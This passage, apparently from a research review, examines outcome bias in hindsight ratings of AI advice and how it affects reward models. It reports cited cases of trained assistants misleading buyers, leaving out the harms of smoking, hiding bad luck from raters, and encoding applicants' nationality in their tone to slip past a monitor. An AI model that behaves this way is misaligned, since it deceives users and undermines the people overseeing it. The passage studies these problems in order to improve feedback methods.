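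Liang and colleagues' set-up nearly allows this comparison. The replies were fixed, so participants who asked the same assistant the same questions in the same scenario read identical text. But only buyers received news about a product, so buyers and non-buyers differed in what they knew as well as in what happened to them. The groups would also be tiny, with 10 people for each assistant in each scenario.

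### Outcomes can be manipulated too

It is plausible that outcomes are harder to inflate than forecasts, but they can still be inflated, as an example from Liang and colleagues shows. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained on hindsight labels described A as the only suitable product, and the customer bought it. A customer who then checks the dishwasher will find that it has adjustable racks and be satisfied, without learning that B would have saved them $180. The simulated customer used in training also learned nothing about the products it did not buy, so raters with hindsight can still have the blind spot that Lang and colleagues describe.

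Another of Williams and colleagues' simulations is more troubling. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asks the assistant. Users who go ahead have a pleasant experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so their ratings reflect the result of their own choice. Training on these ratings taught the assistant to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users into trying it.

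Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and a defender of hindsight can reply that the rating still came too early, since a smoker asked 20 years later might give a very different answer. That reply is fair, but it means the quality of a hindsight rating depends on when someone decides to collect it.

In one mathematical example, Lang and colleagues show that a system trained on what raters can observe will try to "hide bad luck", even though it had no control over the luck. Besides making ratings unfair, outcome bias could give an assistant the same incentive. If users punish it for bad results it did not cause, and it has some influence over what they find out, training will favour keeping those results from them.

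### Evidence from everyday use

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed ratings on people's own conversations. Eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to rate them again when an email on a related topic suggested that they might have acted on the advice. Over two weeks, the researchers collected both ratings for 71 conversations, an average of 44 hours apart.

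Trust changed in 40 of the 71 and fell in 32 of those (p = 0.045). The changes in relevance, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness were mostly for the worse too, but they were not statistically significant. The result for trust is weak evidence, because the researchers tested five qualities and all the ratings came from eight people. Its direction does agree with the store experiment.

The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. Some had tried the advice, some had checked it elsewhere, and others had thought again about what they had asked. One participant confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, and one of them replied that the policy had been repealed. As with the television, the participant discovered the error at the same time as the bad result occurred.

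The difficulty largely disappears when no user's decision comes between the AI's answer and the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict events and rewards it according to how they turn out. The outcome can still depend on luck, but not on whether a user followed the advice.

Advocates of longer horizons now worry mostly about harms that emerge after a session ends. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that labels from single sessions favour agreement and reassurance at the expense of longer-term outcomes. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) raise concerns about effects that build up over months or years, including lost skills and weaker friendships. An immediate rating will miss these effects, but Denton and colleagues concede that such outcomes are hard to attribute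 to particular model behaviours, because so much else happens in a user's life in the meantime.

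## Are ratings that follow results mistaken, and who gets the credit?

Waiting for the result improves a rating only if the rater draws the right conclusion from it. A bad result is sometimes good evidence of bad advice, and ignoring it would also be a mistake. We can call an outcome effect an error only if we know how much the result should have changed the rating. It also matters who caused the result, because a user whose own choices contributed to a success may credit either the AI or themselves.

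### When a result is evidence

Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2021), in *By chance or by choice?*, built an experiment in which results were informative about the choice behind them. Participants formed groups of three, and one member, the decision maker, chose an investment for everyone. An expensive option succeeded 75% of the time and a cheap one 25% of the time. All three shared the returns but the decision maker alone paid the cost, so picking the expensive option was generous. The other two, who never saw the choice, estimated how likely it was that the decision maker had picked the expensive option, first without any information about the result and then supposing that the investment had succeeded or failed.

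Bayes' rule gives the correct estimate. If a member starts out giving the expensive option a probability of m, then after a success the probability should be:

0.75m / (0.75m + 0.25(1 − m))

With m = 0.5, a success raises the estimate to 0.75 and a failure lowers it to 0.25. Success is three times as likely with the expensive option as with the cheap one, so a success multiplies the odds of generosity by 3 and a failure divides them by 3.

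Ratings that follow results can be defended on Bayesian grounds. If good work makes a good result more likely and the rater cannot judge the work directly, the result is evidence of the work's quality and should affect the rating. This applies to a shopper who cannot check a television's resolution and to a user who cannot read code. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. An assistant trained to get good immediate ratings has something like that motive.

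The defence fails when the result is equally likely whether the adviser did well or badly, given what the rater already knows. The ratio is then 1 instead of 3, so the odds should not change. Baron and Hershey's heart case meets this condition, because readers know everything the physician knew.

The ratio is also 1 when the advice had no effect on the result. A user who ignored a recommendation and did something else has tested their own plan. They may discover along the way that the recommendation would have worked. That discovery is evidence about the recommendation, but whether their own plan succeeded adds nothing to it.

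In many cases, a user can reasonably let the result of their own choice affect their rating. Suppose two students choose papers from the same list, provided by an agent, and cannot tell whether it included better ones. The student who gets a poor grade may reasonably think a little less of the agent, and the one who gets a good grade may reasonably think a little more of it. Neither has made an error given what they know. But because the agent gave both the same list, the difference between their ratings carries no information about the agent and is noise in the developer's data.

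### Judging a decision with all the facts

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students judged 15 medical decisions, including the heart operation, on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was good. The students saw each case with both a good and a bad outcome, and nearly half of the pairs got identical ratings, partly because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

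Aiyer and colleagues removed that problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Who decided to operate | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

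These are large effects by the usual standards of psychology. The original estimates for the same cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the two sets hard to compare. Participants rated physicians and patients nearly the same after a success, but rated physicians lower after a failure. People may put more blame on someone who decides for another person. Ethical concerns may also explain some of the gap, since a number of participants cited them when rating the physician and almost nobody did when the patient had decided.

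In the original study, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. In the replication, by contrast, people who were asked after the rating whether the outcome should count averaged more than 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 leaned towards no. Those 44 still rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). So the effect appears even in people who say outcomes should not count, but they are a small minority. Most of the others either believe that results should count or persuaded themselves of this after giving the rating.

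Readers may rate a physician's decision by its result because they suspect that the story leaves out facts, such as a warning sign a real physician would have noticed. To address this possibility, Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing else to notice. The effect was, if anything, clearer. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated a risky choice 9.9 points higher when it won than when it lost. They also rated a safe choice 5 points higher when they learned that the gamble would have lost. The result of an option nobody took can therefore affect how people judge a choice, which could matter for users who turn down advice and later see what it would have brought them.

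Their last experiment is the most striking, because winning was a reason to think worse of the decision. The participants, students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision making, imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was ordinary and half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In two versions, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A red first card made it more likely that the mystery deck was mostly red, so switching was the worse choice. If the first card was black, switching made sense. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let this student decide for them and only 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

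Baron and Hershey suggest several causes of outcome bias. One is that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating, and they found some sign of this for physicians' decisions but not for patients'. People may also apply a good rule of thumb, that bad results come from bad decisions, to cases where it doesn't hold. Some seem to treat luck as a personal quality. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

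This last idea matters for ratings of an AI because it leads people to judge what the adviser is like from a single result. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey had students predict how competent each physician would be in future. The predictions were 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after good outcomes, even though the analysis left out everyone who thought outcomes should count. The effect was small, and the physicians were fictional.

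### Lucky people seem to work harder

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested the same idea by having 266 students play a game in pairs for real money. One player, the principal, won $6 if a die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one winning number, and her partner, the agent, could use his own money to buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. The principal saw how many he had bought, and then saw the die. She could then punish him by paying 25 cents for each dollar she took away from him, up to $4.

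The agent's purchases were his effort, and the principal could see them, so the die roll gave her no information about him. But for the same number of purchases, principals took 67 cents less from the agent if they had won. Each number he bought reduced his punishment by 36 cents, so a lucky roll helped him almost as much as buying two more numbers.

Other principals had to decide on the punishment before they saw the die. For them, each purchase reduced the punishment by 57 cents instead of 36. Knowing the result may therefore not only add noise to a judgement but also draw attention away from what the other person did. The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the effect of luck itself (p = 0.08, and 0.13 under a stricter test).

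A principal who lost may have punished the agent out of disappointment, or to bring the agent's earnings down to her own level. Brownback and Kuhn therefore recruited 99 outsiders who had no stake in the die and had to spend their own money to punish. Good luck counted for as much in the outsiders' decisions as a rise in effort of 1.4 standard deviations, the same figure as for the principals, so disappointment over a personal loss cannot explain how the outsiders responded to luck.

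Another 100 outsiders, who did no punishing, saw an agent's purchases and the die roll from one round, then guessed how many numbers that agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. They earned a dollar if their guess was within 0.1 of the truth. For the same purchases, they guessed 0.16 higher if the principal had won. They thought lucky agents worked harder in general, even though they were paid for accuracy.

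Brownback and Kuhn conclude that mistaken beliefs about character help to drive outcome bias. Their results suggest that something else does too. In the guesses, luck counted for as much as 0.25 standard deviations of effort, against 1.4 in the punishments. If people punished agents only for the character they had inferred, luck should carry the same weight relative to effort in both. The comparison is rough because different people made the guesses and the punishments, but the gap is wide. A thumbs-down is probably closer to a punishment that takes little effort to give than to a paid estimate of someone's average effort, which would make it more prone to outcome bias than such an estimate.

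The agents seem to have understood this. In another version, they could choose whether the principal saw the die before the principal decided on the punishment. They revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and most were willing to pay to reveal a win. Lang and colleagues' mathematical system learned to hide bad luck from its rater because of a similar incentive.

### Too little credit for success

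People in these experiments gave weight to results they should have ignored. Erkal and colleagues found a different error in their investment game, where results were evidence of the decision maker's generosity. A success should have multiplied the odds of generosity by 3, but participants' answers correspond to a factor of about 2.3. A failure should have divided the odds by 3, and their answers correspond to about 2.9, which is not significantly different. These figures come from 205 people. The analysis left out about a quarter of the participants, whose estimates often moved in the wrong direction or never moved. On average, decision makers got about the right amount of blame for failures and too little credit for successes.

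The shortfall came from participants who picked the cheap option when they had to decide for the group. They seem to have assumed that other people were much like themselves, and therefore that a success was probably luck. Participants who picked the expensive option showed no significant bias in how they treated successes. In a second experiment, where each person was either a decision maker or an ordinary member throughout, participants who attributed successes to luck were likewise more likely to say afterwards that they would have chosen the cheap option.

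The two sets of findings are compatible. People may give results a moderate weight in most situations, which is too much when they can see the effort and too little when they can't. This is a conjecture, since nobody seems to have tested both situations on the same people. The missing credit also may not carry over to an AI, because members had grounds to suspect decision makers who could keep money by being selfish, whereas a shopping assistant normally gains nothing by recommending the wrong television.

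A hindsight rater who has no other way to judge the advice is right to mark it down after a failure, and Erkal and colleagues' participants did this about as much as they should have. Marking it down is a mistake when the rater can already see that the advice was good.

### Claiming success

The experiments so far concern results that somebody else produced. Baron and Hershey note that they did not study people judging their own decisions, and a user who rates an AI's advice after acting on it is partly judging their own decision.

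A long line of research describes *self-serving attribution*, the tendency to credit successes to oneself and blame failures on something else. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, measured it with a touchscreen game of whack-a-mole. In some periods players scored by hitting the mole close enough to its centre, and in others the score was random. Without being told which period they were in, players had to say after each hit whether the feedback reflected their skill or chance.

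The 51 players in the analysis chose "skill" significantly more often after a success than after a failure, though they identified the kind of period better than chance after both. A small part of the difference was justified, because players succeeded in 56% of skill trials and 50% of random ones. The rest followed the self-serving pattern. Okamoto and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices and found two sources for this pattern. Players gave more weight to positive feedback, and they behaved as if the scoring zone were larger than it was, so that a miss looked like a good hit with bad luck. Removing the inflated zone from the model worsened its fit more than removing either of the other asymmetries.

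The players had nothing to blame but chance. An AI adviser would have been a more convenient target, but the experiment didn't include one, so whether people would have blamed it is a guess.

*Self-Serving Outcome-Biases in Trait Judgments About the Self* (Allison, Uhles and colleagues, 2006) compared how people judge themselves with how they judge someone else. Students took an invented personality test, and all learned that they had scored in the 70th percentile. For half of them, the cut-off for "broad-minded" was the 65th percentile, so they passed. For the other half it was the 75th, so the same score made them "narrow-minded". Another group read about a student called Chris who had the same score. Participants rated either their own broad-mindedness or Chris's from 1 to 9, before and after the result.

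| Person rated | Change after "broad-minded" | Change after "narrow-minded" |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | +1.39 | −0.18 |
| Chris | +1.50 | −1.56 |

Students accepted both results as accurate for Chris but only the flattering one for themselves. Those who passed thought better of themselves than those who failed did, and they also rated the test as more valid (6.65 out of 9, compared with 5.50). The test was the closest thing in the study to an AI adviser, since it helped produce the person's result. So a user who takes credit for a success may also credit the AI.

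### Why success is the informative case

Suppose a user would rate an AI 5 out of 7 without knowing the result. If the user's feelings about the result affect the rating, it might be 6 after a success and 4 after a failure. If the user takes credit for successes and blames the AI for failures, it might be 5 after a success and 4 after a failure. In both cases, ratings fall after a failure, and successful users give higher ratings than unsuccessful ones. The two explanations can be distinguished only by comparing the rating after a success with the rating the user would have given without knowing the result.

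The robot studies lack that comparison. Their regressions fit one straight line across participants with few and many correct choices, so they cannot show whether success raised the ratings of benevolence or failure lowered them. Aiyer and colleagues' heart case has the same gap, because no group rated the decision without hearing the outcome.

If successes raise ratings, mediocre advice can get good training labels from capable users. If users only lower ratings after failures, the distortion is confined to the bad labels, and a developer would know where to look for it.

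### Experiments with machines

Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, collected ratings before and after a result. In the text version of their experiment, 1,157 people worked together online to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. They believed an AI manager would evaluate their play and choose the best player for a bonus, but the selection was random. Participants rated the manager's fairness, trustworthiness, competence and leadership, its quality as a teammate, and their willingness to work with it.

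Those who won the award rated the manager higher on all six measures. Setting aside the other factors in the experiment, the award accounted for 4.6% to 7.5% of the variation in each rating. Whether the manager was described as highly or less competent accounted for at most 1.4%. Winners raised their earlier ratings, while losers lowered theirs for fairness, competence and trust. So good news can raise ratings of an AI, not just spare it from blame.

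However, the winners' result was a flattering verdict from the AI, not something they had achieved by their own choices. Players who were sure they had played best could also reason that a manager who saw this must be competent. The Bayesian defence therefore covers some of the effect, at least from the point of view of players who did not know that the choice was random. The experiment shows that a favourable result can raise an AI's ratings, but not that people share the credit for their own successes with it.

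Yang and colleagues came closer to that question. In their experiment, 75 people studied 150 pictures and then tried 40 times to pick out a picture they had seen from a pair. Each time, they gave a first answer, saw which picture an automated aid recommended, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether the final answer was right and marked their trust in the aid on a line that was later scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The average changes in trust were:

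| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

Among people who started with the wrong answer and got good advice from the aid, trust rose by about the same amount whether they took the advice and succeeded (1.9) or kept their answer and failed (1.6). The difference was not significant (p = 0.29). Yang and colleagues had expected success to bring a larger gain. They suggest that self-serving bias may have cancelled the extra gain, because people who owed their success to the aid did not want to admit it.

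A simpler explanation is that people adjusted their trust only to the quality of the advice, in which case the two gains should be equal. There were two pictures to choose from, so learning whether their final answer was right also told people whether the aid had been right. Self-serving bias also fits the rest of the table badly. People who failed after ignoring good advice had reason to fault the aid, but they trusted it more. Trust rose more when the aid had corrected a wrong first answer than when it had agreed with a right one (1.9 against 1.2, p < 0.001), which is unlikely if people were protecting their self-image.

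When the advice was bad, the outcome had a clear effect on trust. Among people whose first answer was right, trust fell by 5.0 if the aid's advice led them to change it and by 3.7 if they kept it (p = 0.01, d = 0.36). As in the robot studies, people who had followed bad advice judged most harshly, but they may have differed in other ways from those who resisted it.

In the picture task and the robot missions, people could quickly see which piece of advice had been right. Real advice is often harder to trace to its result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied that situation with a naval battle game in which 26 players divided five aircraft between attack and defence over seven minutes. One AI adviser advised on defence and another on attack, and players saw the final score only at the end. The timing of the defence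 had the larger influence on the score. The defence adviser recommended sending aircraft immediately and in a batch, which did worse than sending them late and gradually.

After a bad game, players who had attacked early, as the attack adviser recommended, often switched to attacking late. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser, since the attack had less to do with the defeat. The pattern is suggestive, but their main test looks only at players who kept the same overall strategy from one game to the next, so any change in their behaviour had to show up somewhere other than defence. A second test, which let defence vary within limits, gave a similar result. However, players who had used the defence adviser's approach also often changed strategy after a bad game, which suggests that some suspected the right adviser.

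Players also rated their trust in each adviser after every game, but the finding is based on their moves. Players can change tactics without blaming anyone, so the finding is not yet evidence about ratings. It does raise a problem for hindsight feedback on long tasks, because users who can't tell which of many recommendations led to a failure may give a low rating to the wrong one.

None of these experiments measured ratings before and after a success that depended on the user's own choices, with advice whose quality stayed the same and was hard to see. Yang and colleagues' null result comes closest, but the quality of the advice in that experiment was obvious. On present evidence, people reliably rate a machine lower when its bad advice hurts them, but it is much less certain that they also rate it higher for successes they brought about themselves.

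### What makes the effect larger, smaller or reversed

The effect seems larger when outcomes are more severe. In the naval game, players moved towards more cautious strategies after heavy defeats than after clear wins (p = 0.043), but there was no reliable difference after milder results. This finding again concerns tactics and comes from a small group, but it fits the robot studies, where following a false report of safety was fatal.

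Being the person affected may also matter. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, gave people short stories in which intentions and results did not always match. When judging harm to others, people blamed more by intention than by outcome. When they took the victim's place, the outcome mattered more. Praise depended more on outcomes from either point of view. This suggests that a user who has lost money would be more influenced by the outcome than a paid annotator reading the same conversation. But luck swayed Brownback and Kuhn's outsiders as much as the players who had lost, so paying someone else to do the rating may not help.

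Other information about the AI can soften the reaction. In Han and colleagues' experiment, players who missed the award judged the manager less harshly on all six ratings if they had read that it was highly competent. Among winners, the description changed only the leadership rating. Firm opinions may have a similar effect. Allison and colleagues found that students who were more certain of how broad-minded they were changed their view of themselves less after the test, though the correlation was modest (−0.26). If this holds for opinions of an AI, results will sway new users more than people who have used it for months.

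The effect can also reverse. In Yang and colleagues' table, people who kept their own answer against the aid's advice lowered their trust in the aid by 3.7 points when they turned out to be right and raised it by 1.6 when they turned out to be wrong. Those who were right had good reason to trust it less, because they had just learned that its advice was bad.

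## Should a label measure the result or the model's contribution?

The dispute about outcomes is partly about what a label is for. If a label should record how well the user fared, it should reflect the result, whatever caused it. Luck and the user's own choices should not affect a label meant to record how good the advice was given what anyone could have known at the time. Decision analysts call this second quantity *decision quality*, and by their definition later events cannot change it. Whether an outcome effect counts as outcome bias depends on which quantity the label is meant to measure, because a rater whose job is to judge the result can hardly be wrong to consider it.

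### Partial return and regret

Both targets have a formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of how a person chooses between two stretches of an agent's behaviour, A and B. In the usual account, the person adds up the rewards within each stretch and tends to prefer the larger sum, the *partial return*:

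P(A preferred to B) = σ(return(A) − return(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with returns as the scores, and Liang and colleagues' theorem assumes a rater of this kind. Knox and colleagues propose *regret* instead, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

V*(s) is the total reward an agent could expect from situation s onwards if it always chose the best action. Q*(s, a) is the total it could expect if it took action a first and chose the best actions after that. Both are averages over everything that might happen next, so neither depends on what actually happens, and the best action has a regret of zero even if it ends in disaster.

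### A good recommendation that turns out badly

Suppose a user has a fixed offer for a painting and asks an assistant whether to accept it or try an auction. The auction is equally likely to bring in 11 more than the offer or 10 less. (The numbers come from a proof by Knox and colleagues.) On average it brings in 0.5 more than the offer, so it is slightly better for someone who cares only about the average. The assistant recommends the auction, the user agrees, and the painting sells for 10 less than the offer.

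A rater now compares this advice with that of a second assistant, which told its user to accept the offer. Under partial return, the first assistant scores −10 and the second scores 0, so the rater almost certainly prefers the second. Under regret, the first assistant has a regret of 0 and the second has 0.5, so the rater prefers the first with a probability of 0.62.

Luck accounts for the whole difference. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove that any return splits into an average return, a part that the agent's actions caused, and a part outside its control. If we take the average return of the best possible agent, the agent's part is simply its regret with a minus sign:

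return = V* − regret + luck

| Advice and result | V* | Regret | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, sells well | 0.5 | 0 | +10.5 | 11 |
| Auction, sells badly | 0.5 | 0 | −10.5 | −10 |
| Accept the offer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Pan and Schölkopf treat luck as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature, which controls everything the agent does not. They don't discuss advisers, but an assistant does not control its user, so the user's choices belong with nature's moves. If the user ignores the advice to hold an auction and sells to a neighbour for 10 less than the offer, the assistant's regret is still zero and the loss counts as luck. The results of the user's own choices therefore count under partial return but not under regret.

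Luck averages out to zero for any given action, so someone who averaged the returns from many auctions would get 0.5 and rank the advice correctly. But pairwise comparisons can lose this information. A rater who judges by results and makes no errors will prefer the auction whenever it went well, which is half the time. The same would be true if a good sale brought in only 9 more than the offer, and then accepting the offer would be the better choice. Knox and colleagues use this example to prove that error-free comparisons of results cannot always reveal which action is best. (Random errors can restore some of the information, because raters make more of them when the gap is small.)

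### Which model people follow

Knox and colleagues tested the two formulas on 50 people who compared short routes in a delivery game. The players knew the payoffs, which included 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and a small cost for most moves. Regret predicted their 1,812 preferences better than partial return, but neither did very well. The average penalty, where lower is better, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The players' choices had a typical probability of about 57% under regret and 54% under partial return.

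Regret did better than partial return because it takes account of where a route leads. Two routes can take the same number of moves while one heads towards the destination and the other away from it, and partial return scores them the same. Regret's better performance doesn't show that people judge decisions rather than results, because every move in the game had a fixed effect and luck played no part.

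*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) adds a third model, *change in expected return*, which adds the rewards received to the improvement in the agent's prospects between the start and the end. Like regret, it takes future prospects into account, but it also counts luck. The failed auction scores −10.5 and accepting the offer scores −0.5, so this model, like partial return, favors accepting the offer. In a game without luck it is identical to regret, so the delivery data support both equally. Those data therefore cannot show whether people still rate a good decision well when bad luck spoils the result. The ratings of the physician in the heart case suggest that many people do not.

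Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly wanted to change how people rate so that their labels match the formula. They taught groups of 10 people to work out either partial return or regret in the delivery game, and both groups' choices moved towards the model they had learned (p < 0.01). When other groups had the same lessons and then rated a different game, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and they note that untrained raters' choices were already fairly close to the regret model.

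Rewording the question would be much easier. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices only slightly, and not significantly, towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then repeated the test in a version of the game where tunnels dropped the vehicle at a random exit. This version is the relevant one for outcome bias because a sensible decision could end badly. The effect was again small and not significant. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", did move choices significantly towards regret, although the researchers had written it to encourage the third model. Perhaps it led people to imagine making the choice before they knew the result.

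With only 9 or 10 people per group, these tests could easily have missed a useful effect. Still, they give little reason to think that a written instruction to judge the decision will be enough to make raters ignore luck.

The training algorithm doesn't settle the question either. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual way of fine-tuning a language model involves the same computation whether we read the reward model's score for a response as a reward or as a measure of how far the response falls short of the best one. Which of these the score measures depends on the question raters answer and what they know when they answer it. A developer could also collect both kinds of label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that labels of the result show that winning the lottery is better than losing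 it, while labels of the contribution show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### Advice for the person who will act on it

The case for measuring results is that people ask for advice because they want things to go well. A rater who looks only at the reasoning could reward an assistant for flawless recommendations that its users will not follow.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show how much this can matter. In their model, a person follows a recommendation with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise does what they did before. One of their examples could describe a clinician offered a new treatment. It works slightly better than the usual one if the clinician also follows the advice at the next step, but returning to old habits then does lasting harm.

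In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's illustrative example, usual practice is worth 0.50 and following all the advice is worth 0.55. A clinician who follows 80% of the advice gets only 0.38, which is worse than usual practice. The new treatment is worth recommending only to someone whose compliance is above 95%. They also prove that, at any level of partial compliance, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Partial compliance is common. In one field experiment they cite, merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations.

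This is a good objection to labels that score advice in the abstract, but it is less of a problem for regret, as long as the averages behind V* and Q* include how users are likely to respond. For the clinician with 80% compliance, recommending the new treatment has a regret of 0.12, since sticking to the usual one would have been worth 0.50. That label reflects what a clinician like this would probably do, whereas a label for the result also reflects what this particular clinician happened to do. The regret label seems the better target for training an adviser, because it still depends on the likely consequences of the advice but doesn't make the assistant responsible for every user's slips.

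This target is hard to measure. The researchers could calculate regret in the delivery game because they had written its rules. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) attempt something similar in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, for a simulated patient with sepsis treated by a clinician and an AI. They estimate that the failed treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at one step. They attribute 46% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. These figures require a full causal model of everyone involved and an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, which observations alone cannot confirm.

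A rater filling in a form has nothing like this, and may have no better evidence than the result. So a developer who wants labels to measure decision quality can still have good reason to let raters see outcomes.

### Approval before the result

Others would keep outcomes away from raters altogether. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. An overseer, either a person or a model, scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Training optimises each step only for its own score, so the agent gains nothing from a step that sets up a higher score later.

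They are concerned with manipulation rather than outcome bias. Rewarding results rewards whatever produced them, including methods the overseer would reject if they understood them. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about the same figures for an English teacher. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not stop this. With the new method, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

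The next experiment directly challenges hindsight feedback. Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by the loan decision a fixed copy of the model then made from it, and the hidden signals reappeared. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. The warning is fair, but the outcome measure in this experiment rewarded the use of forbidden information. A measure of whether a television has the resolution the customer asked for is much closer to what the developer wants and leaves less to exploit.

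Approving steps in advance also has a drawback, because the overseer must be able to foresee which steps are good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an agent that needed approval in advance would have struggled to learn such a move. The overseer's foresight need not be perfect, since agents in a small grid game still did well with quite noisy approval if training looked a few steps ahead. But Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method may reduce performance, and they say it is probably unnecessary for current systems.

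For advice, a more immediate problem is that an assistant can inflate the approval it gets before the result is known. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent a single response from telling raters what they want to hear, and that the agent still has an incentive to make an action look promising. The shop assistant that invents an 8K television, for example, needs only one false sentence to win approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tired overseers may approve a plan because its explanation reads fluently, and that training on their approval could then make careful judgement even harder.

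Farquhar and colleagues would deal with inflated approval separately, by giving overseers better ways to evaluate each step. This is easy for some advice. A rater with the manufacturer's specifications could mark down the false claim about the television before anyone bought it. It is harder for advice about changing careers, because nobody can look up whether the change will suit a particular person.

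## Which outcome effects a reward model learns

When nobody can check advice beforehand, a developer may have to train on ratings influenced by results. The reward model may not learn that influence, even if every rater shows outcome bias. It learns one score for each text from many people's ratings, so effects that vary from person to person for the same text tend to average out.

### Splitting a rating into quality and outcome

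We can write a single rating as a sum:

rating = quality + outcome term + error

Quality is the rating the response would get if the result had no influence. The outcome term is how much knowing the result raises or lowers the rating, and the error covers everything else, such as the rater's mood. The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it can learn the outcome term only as an average over everyone who sent a similar prompt and got a similar response.

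Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information that affects feedback but is missing from the model's inputs. A user's result is hidden context unless the conversation mentions it. The instruction a rater was following is also hidden context, and they measured its effect using a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A reward model trained on all the labels, without being told which instruction applied, preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. Hidden context can therefore affect a reward model, but whether a particular kind does so depends on how it is related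 to the text.

Four constructed examples show the possibilities for outcomes. All their numbers are invented. In the first three, everybody rates, and users give a thumbs-up after 80% of good outcomes and 40% of bad ones. If a share s of the people who get a response have a good outcome, the share who give it a thumbs-up is:

0.8s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.4s

A reward model trained on these labels learns to predict that share.

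### Why much of the effect washes out

Suppose two equally good responses recommend different trains to the airport. Signal failures delay both trains equally often, and 70% of passengers on each arrive on time. Each response gets a thumbs-up from 68% of its users. Many of the individual labels are unfair, because travellers delayed by a signal failure have marked down sound advice. But this affects both responses equally, so the reward model gives them the same score.

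Pure luck does add noise. With 100 ratings of a response, the observed share would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. Luck accounts for only about 15% of the variation in these labels, so a developer who could remove it would need about 15% fewer labels for the same precision.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for pairwise comparisons. With enough data, the reward model ranks responses by their average value to raters if the noise from hidden context is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each. That distribution must also be reasonably well behaved, as normal and uniform distributions are.

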